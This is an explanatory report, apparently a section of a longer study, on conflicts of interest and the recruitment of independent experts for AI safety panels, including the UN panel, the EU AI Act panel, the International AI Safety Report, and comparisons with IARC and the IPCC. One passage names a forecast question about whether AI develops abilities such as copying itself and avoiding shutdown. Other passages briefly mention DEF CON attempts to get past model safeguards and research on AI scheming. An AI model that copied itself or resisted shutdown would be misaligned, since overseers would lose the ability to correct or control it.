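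Others had wanted stricter rules. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, proposed keeping industry-backed people off the panel and consulting companies separately, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. That limit was proposed for a panel with a different structure and would have achieved little in the present one, which has seven working groups. If each member joined one, a group would have about six members, so about half of them could have industry ties.

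A limit on affiliations also misses shared funders. Ten members from ten different universities would count as unconnected under the rule even if one foundation paid for all their research.

At the appointment meeting, Ukraine's representative objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which he called a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained from the vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Inquirer reports that the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. The American representative also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, so better procedures might not have won her support. But the complaint about transparency has some basis, because outsiders can't see how the three agencies cut 2,600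 applications down to 40.

### What happens after a member declares an interest

The founding resolution requires members to declare interests, but doesn't say who assesses the declarations, which interests disqualify someone or what happens to a member who hides one. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed remedies where necessary, including recusal. He considers this a good example of how to manage conflicts. It is better than only collecting declarations, but the public can't check how well it worked.

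The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, complain that the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. They say they don't doubt the members' integrity, but they object that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

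They also think the report gives more attention to catastrophic risk than to harm from existing AI systems, and that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The emphasis could reflect a bias from careers spent on one subject, or a sound judgment about which danger is greater. Readers can't tell which, because the panel didn't explain how it ranked its topics.

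The panel also has to write its own rules of procedure, which Oweke says is the job of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. At the UN's climate panel, governments decide such rules in a plenary. Leaving governments out protects the scientists from political pressure, but it also means that panel members decide how to manage their own conflicts of interest.

According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union asked the co-chairs in June 2026 how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The EU also wanted safeguards to prevent those organisations from joining or gaining access to the panel's private discussions. Pakistan asked for similar protection from large technology companies.

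Bengio had explained at the same meeting how the panel worked. Members ranked the working groups and chose where they could contribute most. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A group of volunteers, with at least one from each working group, handled urgent editorial decisions. He said the drafts were open to prevent overlap between groups, but this also makes it easier for colleagues to notice if someone is steering the text.

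But recusal does little to prevent conflicts of interest in such an open process. An employee of an AI company who stays out of the group that writes about her employer's models can still read its drafts, comment on them in the weekly plenary and volunteer as an editor. She may also learn which criticisms the panel is about to make before her employer's competitors do. To be useful, recusal would have to cover the drafts and the editing too, and the panel could publish who worked on each chapter.

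### The Byline Times investigation

Tucker and colleagues report that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the UN panel's work, but that the panel disclosed no amounts or conditions. The Omidyar Network was also one of the foundations that bought FTX's Anthropic shares. Its stake was tiny and it may have sold it since, but the panel could have mentioned the stake in one sentence. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism, disclosed that it had received Omidyar money.

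On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into the panel. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the "supposedly independent" panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it assesses, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such an acknowledgement is not an admission that anyone's judgment suffered. If the UN had assessed the declarations and agreed recusals, as Kahl says, it must have known of some conflicts before it appointed anyone. Whether its remedies were strong enough matters more, but people could judge that only if the declarations and remedies were public.

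One such tie was public before the panel existed. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop safer AI, started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had once funded OpenAI. These grants give the recipient a reason to please the donor, but not necessarily Anthropic or OpenAI. Bengio has often criticised the race between AI companies, and an organisation working on safer AI may attract more money if today's AI looks dangerous.

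The four members who work for technology companies have a more direct conflict than someone whose institute once received a grant from an investor, because their salaries, and perhaps their shares, come from firms whose products the panel discusses. The official list of members shows their jobs, which may be why an indirect tie through a donor seems more scandalous when a journalist uncovers it.

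### Independence from AI providers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter entry requirement for the scientific panel it created, which has up to 60 experts. The panel advises the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The panel can also formally alert the Office to a model that may be dangerous across the EU, so a biased member could do more immediate damage there than on the UN panel, which only writes reports.

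Experts apply to the Commission, which selects members for their scientific or technical knowledge, their ability to work carefully and objectively, and their independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also aim for a fair balance of gender and geography. Members may not take instructions from anyone. The law requires each member to write a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

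An employee of Google or Microsoft could hardly pass this test, so the four company employees on the UN panel would probably have to leave their jobs to qualify. The test could also exclude people by accident. Under the Act, an organisation can be a provider even if it gives its AI system away, so a university that releases a free tool for doctors might count. If the Commission applied the rule literally, it could exclude a professor at that university who had nothing to do with the tool. It would be more sensible for the Commission to consider whether the expert depends on the provider for money or promotion.

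The test can also miss indirect ties to AI companies. An expert whose salary comes from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company could still qualify, because the foundation isn't a provider. Readers could find the tie in her public declaration only if the form requires her to list her employer's donors as well as her own income.

### How the AI Office plans to score outside evaluators

The AI Office also has to decide which outside evaluators are good enough to test models for developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026 where the Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office invited 20 organisations through a public call, partly based on their experience in evaluating general-purpose AI models, and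 19 took part.

Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or computer security, and how to test models for the most serious risks. They should also be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The participants generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office published its response in October and said its views might change.

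Some of the participants will presumably want good scores themselves. As with AEF-1, the people who know most about evaluation are helping to write rules that will apply to them. The Office at least makes the final decision here, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's members made the final decision on AEF-1 themselves.

A scoring system is more flexible than a ban, but a high score on one criterion can hide a serious weakness on another. In a hypothetical case, one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, while another scores 6 for each. If the Office adds the scores, both get 12, even though the first may depend on the developer for most of its income. A minimum score for independence would prevent skill from making up for such a conflict.

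Setting the minimum standard of independence too high could leave some models with no outside testing. The EU's code of practice for these models lets developers go without outside evaluators if they search for qualified ones and can't find any, so a very strict standard would suit a developer that preferred to test its own models. The Office could avoid this by letting a less independent evaluator do the work and having a neutral reviewer check it.

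The wording also covers only influence from the company that makes the model, so an evaluator partly owned by a rival could satisfy it. Bak-Coleman found the same gap in AEF-1.

### Who chose the writers of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, and Bengio chaired it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

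Kahl explains that Bengio decided the report's scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated a separate panel of advisers. This panel commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the text. This made it hard for a government to remove an embarrassing finding, but it also made the report depend heavily on Bengio's choice of colleagues.

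In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Mila would employ researchers and writers who answered to him as chair. The first reason the government gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with him. The arrangement was practical, since a chair needs staff he can direct, but a writer whose job depends on the chair's institute may find it harder to tell him that he has overstated a risk.

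The British government assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, as the law required. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, and a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed. The assessment may have been thorough, and parts of it may be properly confidential, but a short summary could still have explained who supervised the contract and whether anyone outside Mila reviewed the writers' work.

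Kahl is mainly concerned that nobody examines how an expert's roles affect one another. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel and on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The project granted LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for work he leads. The government says the board has no role in choosing which projects get money, which is an important safeguard. But the board does guide the fund's research priorities, and someone who helps set priorities can affect who is likely to win funding. In October 2026, a member of the Lords also asked which interests board members had declared and what recusal rules applied. The minister's answer didn't cover either point.

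Kahl says these are questions for the institutions and not allegations against Bengio, whose roles were all public. If the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report reach the same conclusion about a danger, they may both be right, but readers should give their agreement less weight than agreement between independent panels, because Bengio has chaired both.

### How the cancer agency uses conflicted specialists

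The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has a way to use experts with conflicts of interest without letting them decide. It brings scientists together to judge whether substances such as asbestos or processed meat can cause cancer, and it gives them different roles:

- Working group members review the evidence, write the text and vote on the conclusion. They must have no real or apparent conflict of interest.
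- Invited specialists have essential knowledge and a conflict. They can answer questions and contribute to discussions, but they can't chair the meeting, write about the cancer evidence or take part in the final judgment.
- Observers, who may come from companies or campaign groups, can attend but can't write or vote.

Before a meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and relevant interests so that outsiders can object. It also takes care that nobody is the only person to assess their own study.

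The rule applies to advocacy money as well as industry money. Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist, was an invited specialist at the 2015 IARC meeting that classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. An environmental advocacy group was paying him a part-time salary at the time. He later became a paid expert for people suing glyphosate's manufacturer, and critics used this to attack IARC's finding even though he had no vote at the meeting. A cooling-off period after the meeting might have spared IARC some of that criticism.

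The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. IARC's second category, the invited specialist, does this fairly well. The UN panel could make its four company employees invited specialists. They could explain how developers test their models, and the other 36 members would write the chapters and settle disagreements. The specialists could still influence the people who vote, as FDA advisers with limited waivers can.

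### How the climate panel handles interests and beliefs

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments and approved observer organisations nominate authors, and elected groups of scientists choose among them. Authors declare their interests on a confidential form. The scientists who run each working group review the forms, and a conflict-of-interest committee that includes legal experts can decide difficult cases. A person with an unresolvable conflict normally can't serve. In rare cases the IPCC may keep someone who can make a unique contribution, but it must disclose the conflict publicly.

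The IPCC adopted this policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised the lack of one. That May, it had announced that renewable sources could supply nearly 80% of the world's energy by the middle of the century. The figure came from a scenario that a Greenpeace employee had helped to write. He was also a lead author of the chapter that discussed it, so he was helping to judge his own work, even if the figure was reasonable. Members of AI panels could easily end up judging their own work too, because many of the best-known measurements of AI progress come from a few evaluators and companies whose staff also advise governments.

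Under the IPCC's policy, a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest unless the person stands to gain from it. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Its conflict-of-interest rule would be a good one for AI panels, because it would stop them from excluding people simply for warning of a catastrophe or dismissing the idea. The IPCC is less independent of governments than the UN's AI panel, because governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line and the AI panel needs no such approval.

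### Comparing the five procedures

| Body | Who nominates and chooses | What disqualifies someone | What the public can see | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Experts apply and governments may nominate; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | UN employment, or two members already sharing the person's nationality or affiliation | Names and affiliations | The resolution names nobody |
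| EU scientific panel | Experts apply; the Commission chooses | Lack of independence from any AI provider | Declarations of interests | The AI Office |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chose writers and senior advisers; governments nominated other advisers | Left to the chair for the people he chose | Names, but not the conflicts assessment for Mila's contract | The British government, for the contract |
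| IARC | Experts apply or others suggest them; the agency chooses | A real or apparent conflict, for writing about cancer evidence and voting | Names and relevant interests, before the meeting | The agency's staff |
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate; elected scientists choose | A conflict that can't be resolved, with rare exceptions | Names; forms stay confidential | Elected scientists and a conflicts committee |

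The UN asks its experts about more kinds of interest than the EU's test of independence from providers covers, but it publishes less of their answers. The UN panel and the IPCC both keep their disclosure forms confidential, which can encourage candour. The IPCC has a permanent committee to act on the forms, but as far as outsiders know, the UN panel does not.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish every member's declaration and create a standing committee with rules on recusal. They point out that the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, so a panel of 40 could do the same. The committee would need at least a few people from outside the panel, since members who meet several times a week may find it awkward to judge one another. Tucker and colleagues leave these changes to governments and UN staff, but the founding resolution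 doesn't prevent members from publishing their own declarations before the first full annual report in 2027.

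## Where independent researchers can be recruited

Strict rules on conflicts of interest are useful only if enough qualified people can meet them. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, but some of the skills needed to check safety claims are common in other professions.

### Doctorates, pay and computing power

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks where people in the United States and Canada go after a doctorate in AI. Of the 442 who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024, 288 (65%) went to industry, 145 to academia and 9 to government. Industry's share was 77% in 2022 and fell because universities hired nearly twice as many people, while the number joining companies hardly changed.

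So companies are not emptying the universities, as many people feared they would. But the figures cover all of AI, not just safety, and new PhDs are rarely ready to lead a review of a frontier model. The US government has a smaller pool to recruit from, because many federal jobs require citizenship and more than half of new American doctorates in AI software fields go to non-residents.

Public employers also pay much less than AI companies. The general pay scale for American federal employees stops just below $200,000 a year, and the UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. A mid-level Anthropic engineer may get $550,000, if the forum comment about the company's offers is right. The gap matters less for short reviews, because three weeks' work at $550,000 a year costs about $32,000. A public body could hire ten reviewers for three weeks at that rate for about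 $320,000.

Companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and academics have far less computing power. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips for researchers across Britain. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips, about 180 times as many, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ.

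The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot scheme for academic computing, relies partly on donations from companies. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects including AI safety. Academics can therefore acquire a tie to an AI company through a public programme.

### Six groups to recruit from

| Group | What they know | Ties that may remain | Training they need |
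|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured and retired academics | Research methods, statistics, a specialist subject | Grants, consulting, former students at AI companies | Practice with current models and agents |
| Government institute staff | Testing methods, secret information about threats | Ministers' priorities, past or future company jobs | The developer's internal systems |
| Safety specialists and auditors | Safety arguments, accidents, checks on controls | Employers that sell services to AI companies | How developers train models and how models fail |
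| Security researchers | How attackers get past safeguards | Rewards for reporting flaws, consulting clients | Measuring behaviour that varies from run to run |
| Former company staff who have sold their shares | Recent training methods, which records exist | Friends, confidentiality agreements, strong views | Auditing practice |
| Generalist forecasters | Estimating probabilities and revising them | Funders, their own published forecasts | The basics of AI and of the argument under review |

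Tenured professors can publish unwelcome findings without losing their jobs, and retired ones no longer need promotion. Academics can also bring ideas that AI specialists would miss. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who joined the UK AI Security Institute, co-wrote the paper that compared research on AI scheming with the failed attempts to teach apes language. But he had also worked for Google DeepMind, so professors can have company ties too.

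Funding may be scarcer than willing academics. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about insularity wrote that the institute had £15 million for a round of grants and could fund only half the projects it wanted to.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that government institutes are the natural choice for work that needs classified information or a lot of independence from companies. In 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Using government institutes is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow. Thurnherr and colleagues add that many tests for biological dangers, such as those of how well a model solves laboratory problems, need no security clearance. Universities could run these tests and leave the secret work to the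 institutes.

*Safety specialists* from aviation and nuclear power know how to challenge an argument that a dangerous system is safe. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had worked on nuclear plant safety, later helped evaluate OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code. Doctors who run drug trials are used to fixing a study's plan before seeing any results, which is also useful. None of these methods transfers perfectly. For example, engineers can work from a pump's known failure rate, but nobody knows how often a new model will do something that no model has done before.

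*Security researchers* are used to working against a company's wishes. In August 2023 more than 2,000 people tried to get past the safeguards of eight developers' models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Security researchers are better at finding flaws than at certifying that there are none, because even a hundred failed attacks may only mean that the attackers lacked time.

*Former company staff* can be useful because they know which internal records to ask for. Beth Barnes, for example, sold her OpenAI shares and founded METR. However, agreements with their former employers and their own past work may limit what former staff can review.

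Generalist forecasters would be most useful on a panel that must quantify a risk. This group also has funding ties. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute for a project in which forecasters debated the danger of AI with specialists.

### A search in six steps

1. **Define the question.** Finding out whether a model could help a beginner make a virus takes biologists and people who can get the best out of a model. Finding out whether a company followed its own safety rules takes auditors. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest working out who is able to do a job before asking which of them should do it.
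2. **List the disqualifying ties.** The recruiter should do this before seeing any names, so that nobody can write a rule to exclude a particular critic. The list should also say which ties a candidate can cure, for instance by selling shares. Hard cases will come up. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether a committee should reject one of the few experts on a rare disease because she helped to lead a trial.
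3. **Look outside the usual networks.** This means writing to professional societies, statistics departments and associations of retired engineers, as well as asking colleagues for names.
4. **Screen the candidates.** The recruiter should interview them, check public records and publish a provisional list, so that outsiders can point out ties that the candidates left out.
5. **Fill gaps by pairing people.** If nobody has both the knowledge and the independence, two people may have them between them.
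6. **Publish the reasons.** The public should learn how many people reached each stage, which ties the recruiter accepted and why.

Officials often resist the third step because they think the best people always have ties. Scott Gottlieb, then at the FDA, argued in The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies* that the agency had little reason to want experts whom nobody else wanted. A drug industry representative told the GAO for its 2008 review that he would question the expertise of someone with few or no potential conflicts.

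A lack of industry offers doesn't show that a researcher lacks ability. A retired statistician may get none because she has stopped looking for work. The GAO's review named retired people, universities and experts in statistics and epidemiology as groups that the FDA could have approached. But advertising alone isn't enough. Staff at two FDA centres said that notices in the government's official journal mostly brought in CVs from people who wanted full-time jobs.

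The fourth step needs several methods because each one misses some conflicts. Ackerley and colleagues describe a search of the published papers of 17 FDA committee members who were already known to have conflicts. The search found direct financial ties for only 11 of them, and three had declared that they had none. The US Environmental Protection Agency's science board and the National Academies use another method, posting candidates' names and biographies for public comment.

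Pairing works best when each person can check something the other can't. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to judge controls and evidence. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives a similar reason for combining former policymakers, journalists and academics. Forum AI, which sells such evaluations, also argues that famous experts are harder to pressure because their reputations are at stake. That may be true of pressure from clients, but famous experts also have more to lose by admitting that an old prediction was wrong.

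A recruiter can prepare for gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leveraging AdComm Membership* recommends a roster of temporary members for FDA advisory committees, to call on when a conflict of interest rules out a member or the committee lacks a skill it needs.

Agencies tend to neglect the last step. In March 2026 the GAO reported on 17 FDA committee meetings about opioids, to which the agency invited an average of 29 members. Members had to stay out 15 times. The FDA granted one waiver for a financial conflict and let members with an apparent conflict take part seven times. These numbers are modest, but outsiders can't judge the decisions behind them. More than 13 years after a law required it, the FDA hadn't issued final guidance on how it decides which financial conflicts matter.

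### What happens to 1,000 candidates

In a hypothetical example, a government agency wants ten people to review a developer's argument that its new model is safe. It finds 1,000 people with at least one of the skills it needs, but only 100 of them know in detail how companies train frontier models.

| Filter | All candidates left | Training specialists left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 |
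| No work for a frontier AI company in the past four years | 600 | 20 |
| No shares in an AI developer | 420 | 10 |
| No recent grants from donors who own AI shares | 210 | 5 |
| No close friend or relative at the developer | 168 | 4 |
| Passes a security check | 126 | 3 |
| Accepts the invitation (one in six) | 21 | 0.5 on average |

Twenty-one people are enough for a panel of ten, but the panel may have nobody who understands how the developer trained the model. The agency can invite only three such specialists, and there is a 58% chance that all three will refuse. The shortage is mostly due to the employment rule, which excludes 80% of the specialists but only 40% of all candidates.

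The next table shows what the agency would gain by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | People who accept | Chance of getting at least one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 42% |
| Require one year away from AI companies, which 800 candidates and 60 specialists can meet | 28 | 81% |
| Let shareholders qualify by selling, which two thirds agree to do | 27 | 60% |
| Allow grants from donors who own AI shares | 42 | 67% |
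| Keep every rule, but pay enough to double the acceptance rate | 42 | 70% |

The calculation assumes that the extra candidates pass the remaining filters as often as the others. Recent company staff would probably pass less often, because more of them have shares and friends in the industry. The agency should try higher pay first, because it brings in as many people as dropping the rule about donors, without adding conflicts of interest. If the agency still has no specialist, it could shorten the employment period for specialists alone and let them advise without a vote.

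It may be realistic to expect one in six invited researchers to accept. More than half of the 12 former FDA committee members whom the GAO interviewed in its earlier review said the time commitment put some people off, and more than half said the same about the disclosure forms. An FDA official said members felt they were "in fishbowls".

To find replacements for committee members with conflicts of interest, Ackerley and colleagues looked closely at about 212 experts and kept 70, which took roughly 88 hours. Thirty of the 70 had stated in print that they had no financial conflicts. In theory, these 30 could have replaced the conflicted members in every field except pharmacology, though some probably had ties that the researchers missed.

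The FDA had more trouble recruiting after its conflict rules became stricter, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. But PharmaVoice cites an analysis of two American vaccine committees where conflicts became much less common. On one, the rate fell from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, and on the other it fell from 11% to zero. So agencies can fill expert panels with few financial conflicts, at least in a field with many academic specialists. AI safety is a smaller and younger field, and the change on the vaccine committees took many years.

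### Drawing names at random

A recruiter who follows every rule can still choose people likely to give a convenient answer. Choosing among qualified candidates by lottery prevents this.

Between 2002 and 2006, Spain used a lottery to choose the professors who decided on academic promotions. *Does Gender Matter for Academic Promotion?* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2011) reports that about 7,000 evaluators judged around 30,000 applications. Each committee had seven members, and evaluators seldom had to step aside because they knew a candidate.

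The lottery stopped candidates from choosing friendly judges, but some got them by luck. In *It's not what you know, but who you know*, Zinovyeva and Bagues report that a candidate's chance of promotion was 78% higher if the draw had put their adviser or a co-author on the committee, so a 10% chance would have become about 18%. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015) finds that when the evaluator was an adviser, colleague or co-author, bias outweighed any benefit from knowing more about the candidate's merits.

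An AI panel should therefore screen candidates before the draw. It should also draw separately for each skill, since a single lottery could easily produce ten statisticians and no biologist.

A lottery also reproduces any imbalance among the candidates. If 60% of them depend on the same funder, those candidates will form a majority on a random panel of five about 68% of the time. The organisers could limit each panel to two people with the same main funder and redraw if the lottery picks more. They should publish the list of candidates before the draw, because whoever compiles it still has a lot of influence.

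### Teams of opponents

A recruiter can also choose people because they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the other two and all the worried participants were specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

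The two groups' estimates barely changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

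The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the participants' forecasts implied that answering one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

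This is a reason to doubt that debate will settle how dangerous AI is. Teams of opponents may do better on a narrower question, such as whether a particular safeguard works. They could agree on a test in advance and write a joint report that separates the facts they accept from the judgments they dispute.

Opponents can also agree on some policies. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others who think extremely powerful AI may arrive soon published an essay with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology". They agreed, among other things, that companies should be more transparent and that auditing is useful.

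However, people with opposite opinions may still share interests. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, and its staff helped find the worried participants. Two opponents who depend on the same donor may both avoid a conclusion that would upset it, so a recruiter should check their funding as well as their views.

A recruiter might also match a strong ally with a weak opponent. To prevent this, the recruiter could sort the screened candidates by their published views and draw names at random from each group. People with no settled view should form their own group, since they may be the easiest to persuade with evidence.
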